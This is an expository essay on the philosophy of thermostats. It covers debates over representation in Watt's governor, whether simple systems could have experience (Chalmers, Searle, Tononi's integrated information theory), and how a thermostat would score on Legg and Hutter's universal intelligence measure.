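Another philosopher, Tim van Gelder, argued in 1995 that a device can regulate something without representing it. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine to keep its flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

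Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one that works like a computer program. It would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Watt's governor does not follow this sequence of steps. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) later summed up his wider view as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems".

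Van Gelder gave four arguments against the claim that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, and Bechtel answered each of them.

The first argument was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that they do not need the word, because they describe a state that stands in for the speed. The speed of a flywheel cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that could move the valve. Likewise, cool air cannot close an electrical contact directly, so thermostats use a strip to close it.

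Van Gelder also pointed out that a mere correlation is not a representation. Bechtel agreed, and said that a representation also needs a user, which in this case is the valve.

Van Gelder's third argument was that angle and speed are not even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind. If the arms have length *l* and turn steadily at angular speed *ω*, their angle *θ* from the vertical satisfies

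cos *θ* = *g* / (*l* *ω*²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For arms 30 centimetres long, this gives about 34° at 60 turns a minute and about 53° at 70. But if the engine suddenly speeds up from 60 to 70, the arms take a moment to rise. As they pass 40°, their angle is the one that belongs to a steady 62 turns a minute. Bechtel saw no difficulty here, because a representation can be late and partly wrong. The strip in a thermostat also takes time to warm up, and we can say that it is a degree behind the room without concluding that it has nothing to do with the room.

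Van Gelder thought his fourth argument was the deepest. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine determine each other at every moment, and he considered this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to describe. Bechtel answered that one thing can stand in for another while also helping to change it.

The electric blanket supports Bechtel on this point. Its control senses the air in the room but heats the bed, which hardly warms that air. The influence therefore runs almost entirely from the air to the control, and van Gelder's fourth argument does not apply. A wall thermostat may contain the same kind of strip, but its furnace warms the air that the strip senses. It would be strange if that difference alone meant that the strip represented the room's temperature in the blanket control but not in the wall thermostat.

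Van Gelder's first argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that an engineer who knows the equations for the arms, the valve and the flywheel can predict everything the governor does without calling anything a representation. The same is true of the control on the sill, since physics alone predicts that the bed will overheat. But nothing in the physics makes this a sensing problem rather than a heating problem. Anyone who blames the sensor for misleading information is already treating the strip as having the job of registering the temperature, whether or not they use the word "representation".

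The concession is small. Bechtel described the governor's representations as very low-level and admitted that the device was not a particularly interesting example. He mentioned others who argue that long-range planning needs richer representations because it deals with things that are not present. The strip has no such representations and responds only to the air touching it.

The accounts based on function give the most plausible explanation of why the manufacturer's warning was true. They require only that the strip has a function and can fail to perform it, so the strip can be wrong about the room without believing anything.

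| Account | Does the strip represent the room's temperature? | Is it wrong on the sill? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication alone | Only where its curvature varies reliably with that temperature | No | A state cannot indicate something that is not so. |
| Dretske | Yes, but it is not a belief | Yes | The manufacturer gave it the function of indicating the room's temperature. |
| Millikan | Yes, or perhaps the sleeper's need for heat | Yes | The heating does its job only if the sleeper would otherwise be cold. |
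| Fodor | No | No | A law connects temperature directly with the bend, so the device infers nothing. |
| Van Gelder, applied to thermostats | No | No | The strip and the room affect each other, which "representation" describes badly. This reason does not cover the blanket. |
| Bechtel, applied to thermostats | Yes, at a very low level | Yes | The strip stands in for the room's temperature, and the switch uses it. |

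## Could there be something it is like to be a thermostat?

Whether a thermostat has experiences is a different question from whether it has beliefs. Its strip can misrepresent the temperature of a room without anything feeling cold. Chalmers came to the question about experience through another philosopher's work on neural networks.

Dan Lloyd wanted to study consciousness in the simplest systems that could help explain it. He chose *connectionist networks*, computer models in which simple units pass signals to one another through adjustable connections. His example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers objected that Lloyd should have considered even simpler systems. He argued that if we can learn something about consciousness from a model with five units, we should be able to learn something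 from a model with one. A thermostat is roughly such a model, since it takes an input, transforms it in a simple way and produces an output.

### Turning Lloyd's reasoning on the thermostat

Chalmers checked the thermostat against Lloyd's own conditions. People can interpret NETtalk as a model of the world, and a thermostat as representing the temperature. Lloyd also required that the world as the system registers it be similar in structure to the world as we register it. NETtalk captures important distinctions among the sounds of English, and a thermostat captures the most important distinction in temperature, between hot and cold.

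The remaining difference was that the same units in a network can carry several pieces of information at once, which a thermostat cannot do. Lloyd thought this ability resembled the way a person takes in many aspects of a Tudor cottage together. Chalmers offered to add a second unit, making a "superthermostat", but he doubted that this was necessary. He imagined a traumatised creature that could no longer sense anything except hot and cold but still had experience, though of a very poor kind.

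Chalmers was teasing Lloyd, but he drew a serious lesson from the exercise, which is that it is surprisingly hard to say what a system must do to have experiences. It need not be able to report them, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences but cannot report them. Introspection also seems unnecessary. People experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about those experiences, and a dog might see perfectly well without being able to monitor its own seeing. Some people say that consciousness simply needs enough complexity, but Chalmers answered that complexity never matters by itself. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it. If consciousness requires complexity too, that must be because of something complexity makes possible, and it is hard to say what that is.

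Judging from colour vision, Chalmers thought the essential thing for experience was to make certain discriminations and make the results available to the whole system for controlling behaviour. Even a very simple system might do that, so he thought it just possible that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

That condition may be more demanding than he suggested. When a driver sees a red light, the information is available for braking, complaining about the delay and remembering the light afterwards, whereas a thermostat's reading is available to only one switch. Someone who thinks experience depends on information being widely available can accept everything Chalmers said about dogs and still deny that a thermostat has experience.

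Lloyd conceded that NETtalk feels nothing, and called it only a *model* of experience. Chalmers found this harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk has experiences, because a model ought to explain what it models. A network or a thermostat can show how a system tells hot from cold and acts on the difference, but not why doing so should feel like anything. Philosophers call this problem the *explanatory gap*. Chalmers thought that a bigger network would not narrow the gap. A very simple model is useful because nobody can suppose that the missing explanation lies in a part they haven't examined.

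### Information with two sides

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) concluded that no description of physical processes can explain experience by itself, and that a theory of consciousness needs basic laws connecting physical processes to experience. He suggested that these laws might concern information. He called the chapter containing this suggestion speculative, and described its ideas as the ones in the book "most likely to be entirely wrong".

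He started from the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who treated information as the selection of one state from a range of possible ones. This differs from information *about* something, which was Dretske's subject. An *information space* is a range of possible states, together with the relations of similarity and difference among them. A state in a space of *n* states carries log₂ *n* bits of information, so a choice between two states carries one bit.

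Physical objects realise these abstract spaces through their effects. A light switch can be in infinitely many positions, but most differences in position don't affect the lamp. In Chalmers's example, the lamp is on when the switch is all the way up or a quarter of the way down, and off once the switch is more than about a third of the way down. The switch therefore realises a space of two states. A dimmer realises a continuous space, since each small turn changes the brightness.

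Chalmers had in mind a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling. It has three states: one leads to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. Three states can carry about 1.6 bits of information.

The number of states a thermostat has depends on which of its effects we count. The simple thermostat, which controls only heating, also has three states if we count its signals to the furnace, but only two if we count whether the furnace is on or off.

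Experiences form information spaces as well. Colour experiences vary in three dimensions, and each shade of red has a position among them. Chalmers argued that the brain must contain a space with the same structure, because people can report all these differences and act on them. He proposed a *double-aspect principle*, that information has a physical aspect and an experiential one. Whenever someone has an experience, the brain is in a corresponding information state. He was more careful about the converse, claiming that being in an information state goes with having an experience for *at least some* of the information spaces that physical things realise. If this is true of all of them, his thermostat has three kinds of experience; otherwise, we need to know which spaces it is true of.

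Chalmers's most interesting argument for the principle concerns what people say about their own experience. Suppose a machine can see colours and reflect on its seeing. The later stages of its processing receive only a colour's position in the three-dimensional space, with no information about wavelengths or circuits. When asked how red differs from green, the machine can only answer that they are just different, which is what people say too. Chalmers suggested that if information states explain why we *judge* that we have indescribable experiences, they may also be responsible for the experiences.

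This gives some support for a link between information and consciousness in people, but much less in thermostats. The machine makes its judgements because later stages of processing receive the information and can reflect on it. A thermostat has the information but not those stages, so it has only part of what explains the machine's judgements.

### Where would experience stop?

Chalmers argues that a thermostat might have experience mainly by considering a series of simpler and simpler systems. People have complex perception and complex experience. Mice may have little sense of self, but they make many perceptual distinctions, and it is natural to suppose that their experience contains as many. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer. If experience disappeared somewhere among these animals, either rich experience would vanish all at once, or it would shrink faster than perception, leaving some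 animals with experience much simpler than their perception. Chalmers thought it at least as plausible that the two shrink together. Experience would then disappear only after reaching its simplest possible form, which would most naturally be found in a system with the simplest possible perception, such as a thermostat.

Chalmers also thought that any particular starting point for experience would be arbitrary. Why should a system with *n* + 1 parts have experience if one with *n* parts has none? There is no exact point at which a man becomes bald, because the word "bald" is vague. Chalmers doubted that experience could be vague in this way, because it is hard to see how there could be no fact about whether a system feels anything. And if experience is as fundamental as mass or charge, one would expect to find it throughout nature, rather than only in a few complicated things that appeared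 late in the universe's history.

He imagined little inner life for the thermostat. He suggested that its states might be like seeing only black, only white or only grey, though even this is too rich because it implies a visual field. He settled on an unarticulated "flash" of experience, without concepts or thought. The thermostat would not be intelligent or self-aware. He preferred to say that the experiences are *associated with* the thermostat rather than that it has them, much as we say that a person, not a brain, has experiences. He did not know whether it would feel anything while it stayed in one state, as the simple thermostat does for the ten minutes before it turns the heating on.

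The lack of an obvious point at which experience stops is weak evidence that there isn't one. Chalmers wrote that he could see nothing that experience obviously requires and thermostats lack. But by his own account, nobody yet knows the laws that connect physical processes with experience, so we shouldn't expect the stopping point to be obvious. The freezing point of water would also seem arbitrary to anyone who didn't know why water freezes, and experience could have a similar threshold.

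The series also changes several things at once, since nerve cells, learning and a body that has to be kept alive all disappear somewhere between the slug and the thermostat. Chalmers arranged his systems by complexity, although he had insisted in the commentary on Lloyd that complexity matters only through what it makes possible. If experience depends on one of the features that disappear, it stops at the point where that feature is lost.

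He himself allowed for another way to avoid the conclusion that thermostats have experiences. Simple systems might have only *protophenomenal* properties, which are the ingredients of experiences but not experiences themselves. Experience could then fade out gradually between the mouse and the thermostat, but this view introduces a kind of property that nobody understands.

Chalmers was more successful in showing that the usual reasons for dismissing the idea are poor. We can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning experience, but he expected the same to be true of brains once we understand them fully. We find neither an experience nor anyone to have it when we take a thermostat apart, but we wouldn't find them by opening a skull either. He also saw no reason why it should matter that a thermostat isn't alive. These replies answer some of the objections to the idea that thermostats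 have experiences, but they don't give us a reason to believe it.

### Light switches, rocks and crowded heads

If information is enough for experience, things simpler than a thermostat would have experiences too. A light switch has two states, so it would have two experiences. A rock expands and contracts with the temperature, and even an electron has different states, so they would also have experiences. Chalmers wrote that, on this view, there would probably be experience wherever one thing affects another. This is a form of *panpsychism*, the view that everything has a mind, although he thought that such simple experiences might fall well short of what people mean by a mind.

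David Chalmers wanted to treat rocks and thermostats a little differently. People pick out a thermostat as something that processes information, so there is one obvious information space to associate with it. They pick out a rock only as an object, so it would contain many systems with experiences, none of them especially the rock's. This may be a sensible way to talk, but how people classify an object cannot determine which experiences exist. The simple thermostat has three states on one way of counting and two on another, and if all information has an experiential side, both sets of experiences ought to exist.

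This kind of multiplication troubled Chalmers more than the thermostat did. Most of what the brain does seems to be unconscious. The unrestricted principle implies that this processing comes with experiences too, but that they belong to other subjects. Because we can usually divide the brain's causes and effects in many slightly different ways, a single head might contain several subjects with almost identical experiences.

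Chalmers therefore looked for ways to restrict the principle. It might apply only to *amplified* information, meaning information that comes to have large effects. A thermostat does well on that test, since a tiny movement of the strip controls a furnace. Alternatively, only certain kinds of causation might count. Chalmers suspected that some restriction was correct but that thermostats might pass it. He regarded panpsychism as an open question, and was much more confident that experience is something over and above the physical facts.

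### Searle's review and the exchange that followed

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, Searle (1997) thought that a theory that makes thermostats conscious refutes itself. He compared Chalmers to someone who works out that 2 + 2 = 7 and decides that perhaps it does. Chalmers had written that anyone who finds conscious thermostats crazy should explain why. Searle answered that anything else that causes consciousness must have powers equal to the brain's, as he had argued for intentionality in 1980. In the same way, a diesel engine must have at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive the same car as fast. He wrote that the thermostat on his wall did not have enough structure even to be "a remote candidate" for consciousness.

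Searle added that "thermostat" does not name any one kind of physical object. His own contained a bimetallic strip, others used mercury, and a person could do the job by watching a thermometer and switching the furnace on and off. He concluded that thermostats as a class had nothing in them for anyone to examine. This would not have worried Chalmers, who held that a system's organisation matters, whatever its material. On the unrestricted principle, the person watching the thermometer would have their own experience and also be part of a system that had a thermostat's flash of experience.

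Chalmers and Searle continued the argument in an exchange of letters, *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (1997). Chalmers protested that he was agnostic about panpsychism and had only explored it. He agreed that a conscious system needs the power to produce consciousness, but called this trivial and said the question was whether a thermostat has the necessary structure. Searle was astonished that Chalmers claimed to be agnostic, since Chalmers's book contained pages of argument for panpsychism and a description of what thermostats might experience.

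The text supports Chalmers on this, though Searle's misreading is understandable. In a longer reply on his website, Chalmers pointed to the phrase "at least some" in his statement of the double-aspect principle. Only an unrestricted version leads to panpsychism, and he had remained neutral between the versions. He added that he thought even the restricted principle was more likely to be wrong than right.

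Searle's best evidence about thermostats was that people lose consciousness when an anaesthetic or a blow to the head interferes with particular processes in the brain. Chalmers answered that this leaves open whether simpler systems are conscious, which is a reason to be agnostic. He was right that the evidence doesn't prove Searle's conclusion, but it is a problem for the unrestricted principle, because a brain in dreamless sleep still processes information, apparently without any experience. Defenders of the principle have to say that the experiences exist but belong to some other subject, who can never report them. Observations of sleeping or unconscious people could then neither support the principle nor count against it.

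Searle also argued that information, like a thermostat's beliefs, is observer-relative. We can learn a tree's age from its rings only if we can interpret them, and if we ignore all observers, everything contains information and the word means nothing. Chalmers replied that everything has mass too, but the sun's particular mass still explains how strong its gravity is. Similarly, a theory could rely on a system's particular organisation. This seems right for the link between the strip and the temperature, but somebody still has to choose whether to follow the thermostat's effects as far as the signal or as far as the furnace, and Chalmers gave no rule for choosing.

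### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed a theory that does include a rule. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) begins by comparing a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor. Both face a blank screen that turns on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps when the screen is on. The photodiode has two possible states, so it generates one bit of information. The person could have been in an enormous number of other states, such as those that go with seeing each frame of every possible film, and so generates vastly more information.

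The amount of information can't be the whole answer, because a digital camera with a million such photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and nobody thinks it is conscious. The camera's photodiodes do not affect one another, so if somebody cut the chip into a million pieces, each piece would respond just as before. Tononi concluded that consciousness depends on *integrated* information, which a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately.

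He called the quantity of integrated information Φ (phi). To calculate it, one divides a set of parts into two groups, A and B, puts A into all its possible states at random, and measures in bits how far this determines the state of B. One then does the same from B to A and adds the two results:

EI(A ⇄ B) = EI(A → B) + EI(B → A)

EI stands for "effective information". One repeats this calculation for every way of dividing the set, to find the division across which the groups affect each other least for their size. Φ is the effective information across that division, and for the camera it is zero. If Φ is above zero, and the set is not part of a larger one with a higher Φ, Tononi calls the set a *complex* and takes it to be a subject of experience, which is more conscious the higher its Φ.

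To apply this to a heating system, suppose that the strip, the contact, the furnace and the air in the room each have two states, and that each determines the state of the next, with the air acting back on the strip. The strip and the contact by themselves have a Φ of 1 bit, since the strip determines the contact but not vice versa. The whole loop has a Φ of 2 bits, because wherever we divide it, at least one influence crosses in each direction, so the strip and the contact are only part of a larger whole. If anything here has experiences, it is the heating system together with the air in the room, not the device on the wall.

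Tononi's statements about the photodiode have varied. In 2004 he wrote that it presumably does not see light, and *Qualia*, a 2009 paper, repeats the "presumably". But in a 2013 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Searle quoted a 2008 paper in which Tononi wrote that, strictly speaking, a photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness".

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014) revises the theory so that the answer depends on how the photodiode works. If its detector only drives an output, there is no experience, because nothing inside the device acts back on the detector. The same is true of any system in which signals only travel forwards, however large or clever. In another design, the detector switches on a second part, which makes the detector more sensitive to light at the next step. Each part now affects the other, so this photodiode is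 conscious, with a Φ of 1. Its experience is roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". That has nothing to do with light, so a temperature sensor with the same two parts would have exactly the same experience.

The table applies the 2014 rule to thermostats.

| System | Does anything inside it act back on the sensor? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Strip and contact, with no dead band | No | No experience |
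| Strip, contact, furnace and room air | Yes: the warmed air bends the strip | Possibly a minimal experience, belonging to the whole loop |
| Wall thermostat with an anticipator | Yes: the anticipator heats the strip while the furnace runs | Possibly a minimal experience, belonging to the device |
| Simple thermostat with a dead band | Depends on how it stores its one bit of memory | Unclear |

The last case is awkward because the conscious photodiode also has a dead band. Its detector needs two signals to switch on. Both can come from light, but once both parts are on, one light signal keeps them on because the second part supplies the other. With no light they go off. With one light signal, then, the photodiode can stay on if it was on and off if it was off, much as a thermostat does between 19 °C and 21 °C. An electronic thermostat might use two separate parts to do this, much like the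 photodiode, whereas a snap disc does it with one piece of metal. If the disc counts as a single part, there is nothing to integrate under the 2004 definition, which applies only to sets of two or more. If its centre and rim count as two parts, they hold each other in position, forming a loop like the photodiode's. Tononi would choose whichever level of detail gives the highest Φ, but that would be very hard to calculate for a disc of brass and steel.

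The loop through the room is also very slow. Φ depends on the period over which one measures the effects. Tononi expected Φ in the brain to be zero over a fraction of a millisecond and highest over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A furnace barely changes a room's temperature in a tenth of a second, so the heating system would integrate information only over minutes, and a single moment of its experience would presumably last about that long.

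In the letters to The New York Review of Books, Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch explained that only "local maxima" of integrated information exist as conscious subjects. They used this to deny that the United States has a consciousness in addition to those of its citizens. A thermostat with an anticipator contains a fast loop and a slow one that share a strip. By the same reasoning, only the loop with the higher Φ would have experiences.

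The theory therefore gives a reasoned stopping point, which Chalmers could not find. Some of its results are hard to believe, such as that adding a short piece of heated wire to a thermostat might give it an experience. But Tononi can at least explain why regulation by itself does not have to be felt. While someone looks at a blue screen, circuits at the base of their brain keep their blood pressure steady, much as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady, and the person does not feel it happening. He predicted that these circuits lie outside the main complex.

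Searle's deepest objection in the same exchange was that nobody had given a reason why integrated information should feel like anything. Calculating a photodiode's Φ from its physics would not close this explanatory gap, because it would not tell us why there should be something it is like to be the photodiode. Tononi answers by treating experience as the same thing as integrated information, and as a basic quantity like mass or charge, and so proposes that explanation stops there.

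The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that a theory of consciousness must agree with the clear cases. If a thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, we replace the thermometer, and perhaps the theory behind it. This would be a strong argument against anyone who ranked a thermostat as more conscious than a person, but neither Chalmers nor Tononi does. It is less clear that a thermostat has no experience at all, because people learned that boiling water is hotter than ice by touching them, and nobody has ever checked what it is like to be a thermostat.

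### A theory that excludes thermostats

On the *higher-order thought* theory, a mental state is conscious only if the system that has it also has a thought about that state. Someone who consciously sees red is also thinking, in some minimal way, that they are seeing red. Lloyd objected that this leads to an endless series of thoughts about thoughts, but Chalmers defended the theory on this point because the further thought does not have to be conscious. The strip in a thermostat registers that the room is cold, but nothing in the device has a thought about that state, so on this theory there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat.

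Chalmers's examples of dogs and the edges of vision count against the theory, and he thought it explained reflecting on experience better than having it. Its defenders can reply that the necessary thoughts might be simple enough for a dog to have. But the simpler they are, the easier it is for a machine to have them. Suppose a thermostat has a second switch that closes whenever the first one does and lights a lamp marked "heating". The second switch registers a state of the first. If that counts as a thought about the thermostat's own state, the theory no longer rules out consciousness in a thermostat with two switches. Otherwise, its defenders have to say what makes a state a thought, and McCarthy, Searle, Dennett and Bennett could not agree on a similar question.

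## How does a thermostat score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence?

Philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat's internal states count as beliefs or feelings. Its intelligence may be easier to settle, because we can define intelligence by what a system achieves, without considering its internal states. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common and arrived at this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed the definition as a formula, which they wanted to cover humans, dogs, flies and robots. It also covers thermostats, though they did not rank one.

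### From a sentence to a formula

In this framework, an *agent* is anything that receives signals and sends signals back, and an *environment* is whatever it exchanges them with. The two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 indicating how good the agent's situation is, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments, so the same setup covers winning at chess and keeping a room warm. One of Legg and Hutter's examples pairs cold with a reward of 0, warm with 1 and hot with 0.3, which would suit a heating system.

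An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its next action from what it has observed and done so far. Legg and Hutter defined the *universal intelligence* of a policy as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent's policy |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1 |
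| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | An instruction to add up the results for every computable environment whose total reward stays within the limit |
| Υ(π) | The policy's score (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon) |

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. The length of a program also depends on which computer runs it. Legg and Hutter called this computer the *reference machine* and left the choice partly open.

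Legg and Hutter could not give all environments the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 expects 10 to come next. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent to do well on average if it expected simple patterns, so they had to give simple environments more weight.

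No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so nobody can calculate a thermostat's exact score. But one can still reason about how it compares with other scores.

### The thermostat as an agent

The simple thermostat fits the framework easily. It observes the temperature and has two actions, heating on and heating off. Its policy is to heat only if the room touched 19 °C more recently than 21 °C. Legg and Hutter pointed out that their framework is, with the parts renamed, the standard one in control theory, where a *controller* acts on a *plant*. The thermostat is the controller, and the furnace and the room are the plant. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drew the same comparison in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), where they set out to turn the measure into a practical test.

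However, a thermostat has no input for the reward. The framework allows this, since a policy may ignore any of the signals it receives, but it means that a thermostat cannot detect how well it is doing or what its goal is supposed to be. On Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment sets the goal, which may differ from the set point on the dial. If the environment rewards keeping a larder cold, a thermostat that heats the larder to a warmer set point will lose reward even though it is working as designed.

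The measure scores the thermostat on rewards from its environment rather than on its one "goal", a room at 20 °C. This may seem unfair, but if each device could supply its own goal, a switch stuck in the "off" position would succeed perfectly by staying off. Legg and Hutter kept rewards out of the agent's control for a similar reason, because a perfect agent could simply give itself the maximum. They admitted that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents and that a separate "goal system" would be more accurate, but they made rewards part of the environment to keep the formula simple.

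### Where the published ranking would put it

Legg and Hutter ranked several agents by reasoning from the formula, without running any tests. Apart from agents designed to do badly, the lowest-ranked was one that acts at random. It collects some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.

Legg and Hutter also gave a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue collects a lot of reward in the chess environment, but it can do nothing else, and that environment has a small weight because specifying the game takes a fairly long program. They remarked that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

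Legg and Hutter ranked a very basic learner above Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can pick up simple regularities in a vast number of environments. Legg and Hutter ranked a learner that also takes the previous cycle into account above this one, and a learner that plans two steps ahead above both. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no real computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

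A thermostat's place in this ranking has to be inferred. Like Deep Blue, it does one job very well and cannot adapt to any other, so the same argument seems to apply in full, and the thermostat should rank below the basic learner. It is less clear whether it would rank above the random agent, because it would do better in environments that reward heating a cold room but worse in those that reward the opposite.

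The ranking also does not hold in every environment. Legg and Hutter described a playground slide on which an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down whatever it does, and earns sixteen times what resting would have earned in that cycle. Rewards halve each cycle, so an agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that climbs whenever it can collects 1/3. The basic learner looks only one reward ahead, so it mostly rests. A switch stuck on "climb" earns the maximum of 1/3 without sensing or learning anything. Any policy does well in some environments by luck, so its score depends on how well it does on average across all of them.

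### A toy case

A small invented example makes the averaging visible. Suppose there are only four environments. In each of them the reading is "cold" half the time and "hot" half the time, whatever the agent does, and the agent can heat or stay off. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, and an agent's result is its average reward over a long run. (Real rooms warm up when somebody heats them, but leaving that out makes the sums easy.)

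| Environment | What it rewards | Thermostat | Always heat | Random | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | Heating when cold, off when hot | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |
| Reversed room | Off when cold, heating when hot | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |
| Heat only | Heating, whatever the reading | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |
| Off only | Staying off, whatever the reading | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |
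| **Score with equal weights** | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |
| **Score with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25** | | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |

With equal weights, the thermostat does no better than a switch stuck on "heat" or an agent that tosses a coin, because its losses in the reversed room cancel its gains in the ordinary one. The learner tries both actions after each reading and then sticks to the one that earns more reward, so its score approaches 1 in every room. Legg and Hutter's own basic learner would level off at 0.95, because it always acts at random a tenth of the time. The thermostat scores 1 in the ordinary room, so it beats the basic learner there.

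With the uneven weights, the ordinary room counts four times as much as the reversed one, and the thermostat's score rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65. The score of a thermostat with its switch wired backwards falls to 0.35, although neither device has changed. A fixed policy's score rises only when the weights favour the environments where it does well, and here someone chose the weights by hand.

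In Legg and Hutter's formula the weights come from program length, and a factor of four in weight corresponds to a difference of two bits in length. It is hard to say why the ordinary room's program should be two bits shorter than the reversed room's. Suppose a programmer writes "cold" and "heat" as 1, and "hot" and "off" as 0. The ordinary room then rewards an action that equals the reading, and the reversed room rewards one that differs from it. If the programmer instead writes "cold" as 0 and "hot" as 1, each room gets the other's description. Any advantage the thermostat gets from the shorter description may be due only to this choice of labels.

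The toy case also overstates the learner's advantage, because early mistakes don't lower its score in the long run. In the actual measure the total reward is at most 1, so the rewards have to shrink or stop. Suppose that a right action earns 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on. A learner that knows it is in one of the four environments still has to guess the first time it sees each reading. With equal weights, it loses 1/4 on average on its first guess and 1/12 on the other, and scores 2/3. With the uneven weights, a learner that copies the thermostat until a missing reward shows that an action is wrong scores about 0.77, against the thermostat's 0.65. The learner still scores higher, but its lead over a device with the right habit built in is much smaller than in the toy case.

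### Who chooses the weights?

Giving all environments equal weight can make the measure useless. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, considered finite environments that never return to the same state. He proved that if all such environments of a given size have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. The past then doesn't help an agent predict the future, so a learner does no better than a thermostat or a coin. The learner does well in the toy case only because "cold" keeps coming back and always calls for the same response. Legg and Hutter avoid Hibbard's result by giving more weight to simple environments, which tend to have patterns that an agent can find.

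Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines. They acknowledged that the change could still alter which of two agents scores higher, but thought that natural choices of machine would have little effect on the order of the simple agents they had discussed.

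Hibbard showed how much an unnatural choice can do. Pick any environment, such as an ordinary room whose rewards add up to 1, and build a reference machine as follows:

1. The one-digit program "1" produces the room.
2. Programs that begin with between one and seven zeros and then a 1 produce nothing.
3. Every other environment needs eight zeros in front of its usual program.

The room now has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.01. A thermostat that collects the full reward in the room scores between 0.5 and 0.51. A switch stuck on "heat", which earns half as much there, scores between 0.25 and 0.26. No agent can outscore the thermostat by more than 0.01.

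Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a stronger result. For any policy that a computer can follow, even one that is good at nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the highest score possible on that machine. Applied to a thermostat, the proof starts with an ordinary weighted mixture of environments and adds one more, which behaves exactly like the whole mixture as long as the agent does what a thermostat would do. The first time the agent does anything else, the rewards drop to 0 and stay there forever. On a machine that gives this extra environment far more weight than the rest, an agent that departs from the thermostat's policy has almost nothing left to gain, so the thermostat's policy is nearly the best there is.

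The same trick works for the policy of doing nothing. It also works in reverse, since on some reference machines even AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had helped to devise the measure.

"Entirely" may be too strong, because nobody would choose such a machine except to make this point. Leike and Hutter themselves said that their machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They considered requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but somebody has to choose the standard machine too. The requirement may also be too weak to exclude a machine that favours thermostats. A description of a rigged machine has to include the policy it favours, and few policies are shorter to describe than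 a thermostat's. For translation in the other direction, Leike and Hutter's bound on the program's length is only ten bits for a tolerance of 0.001.

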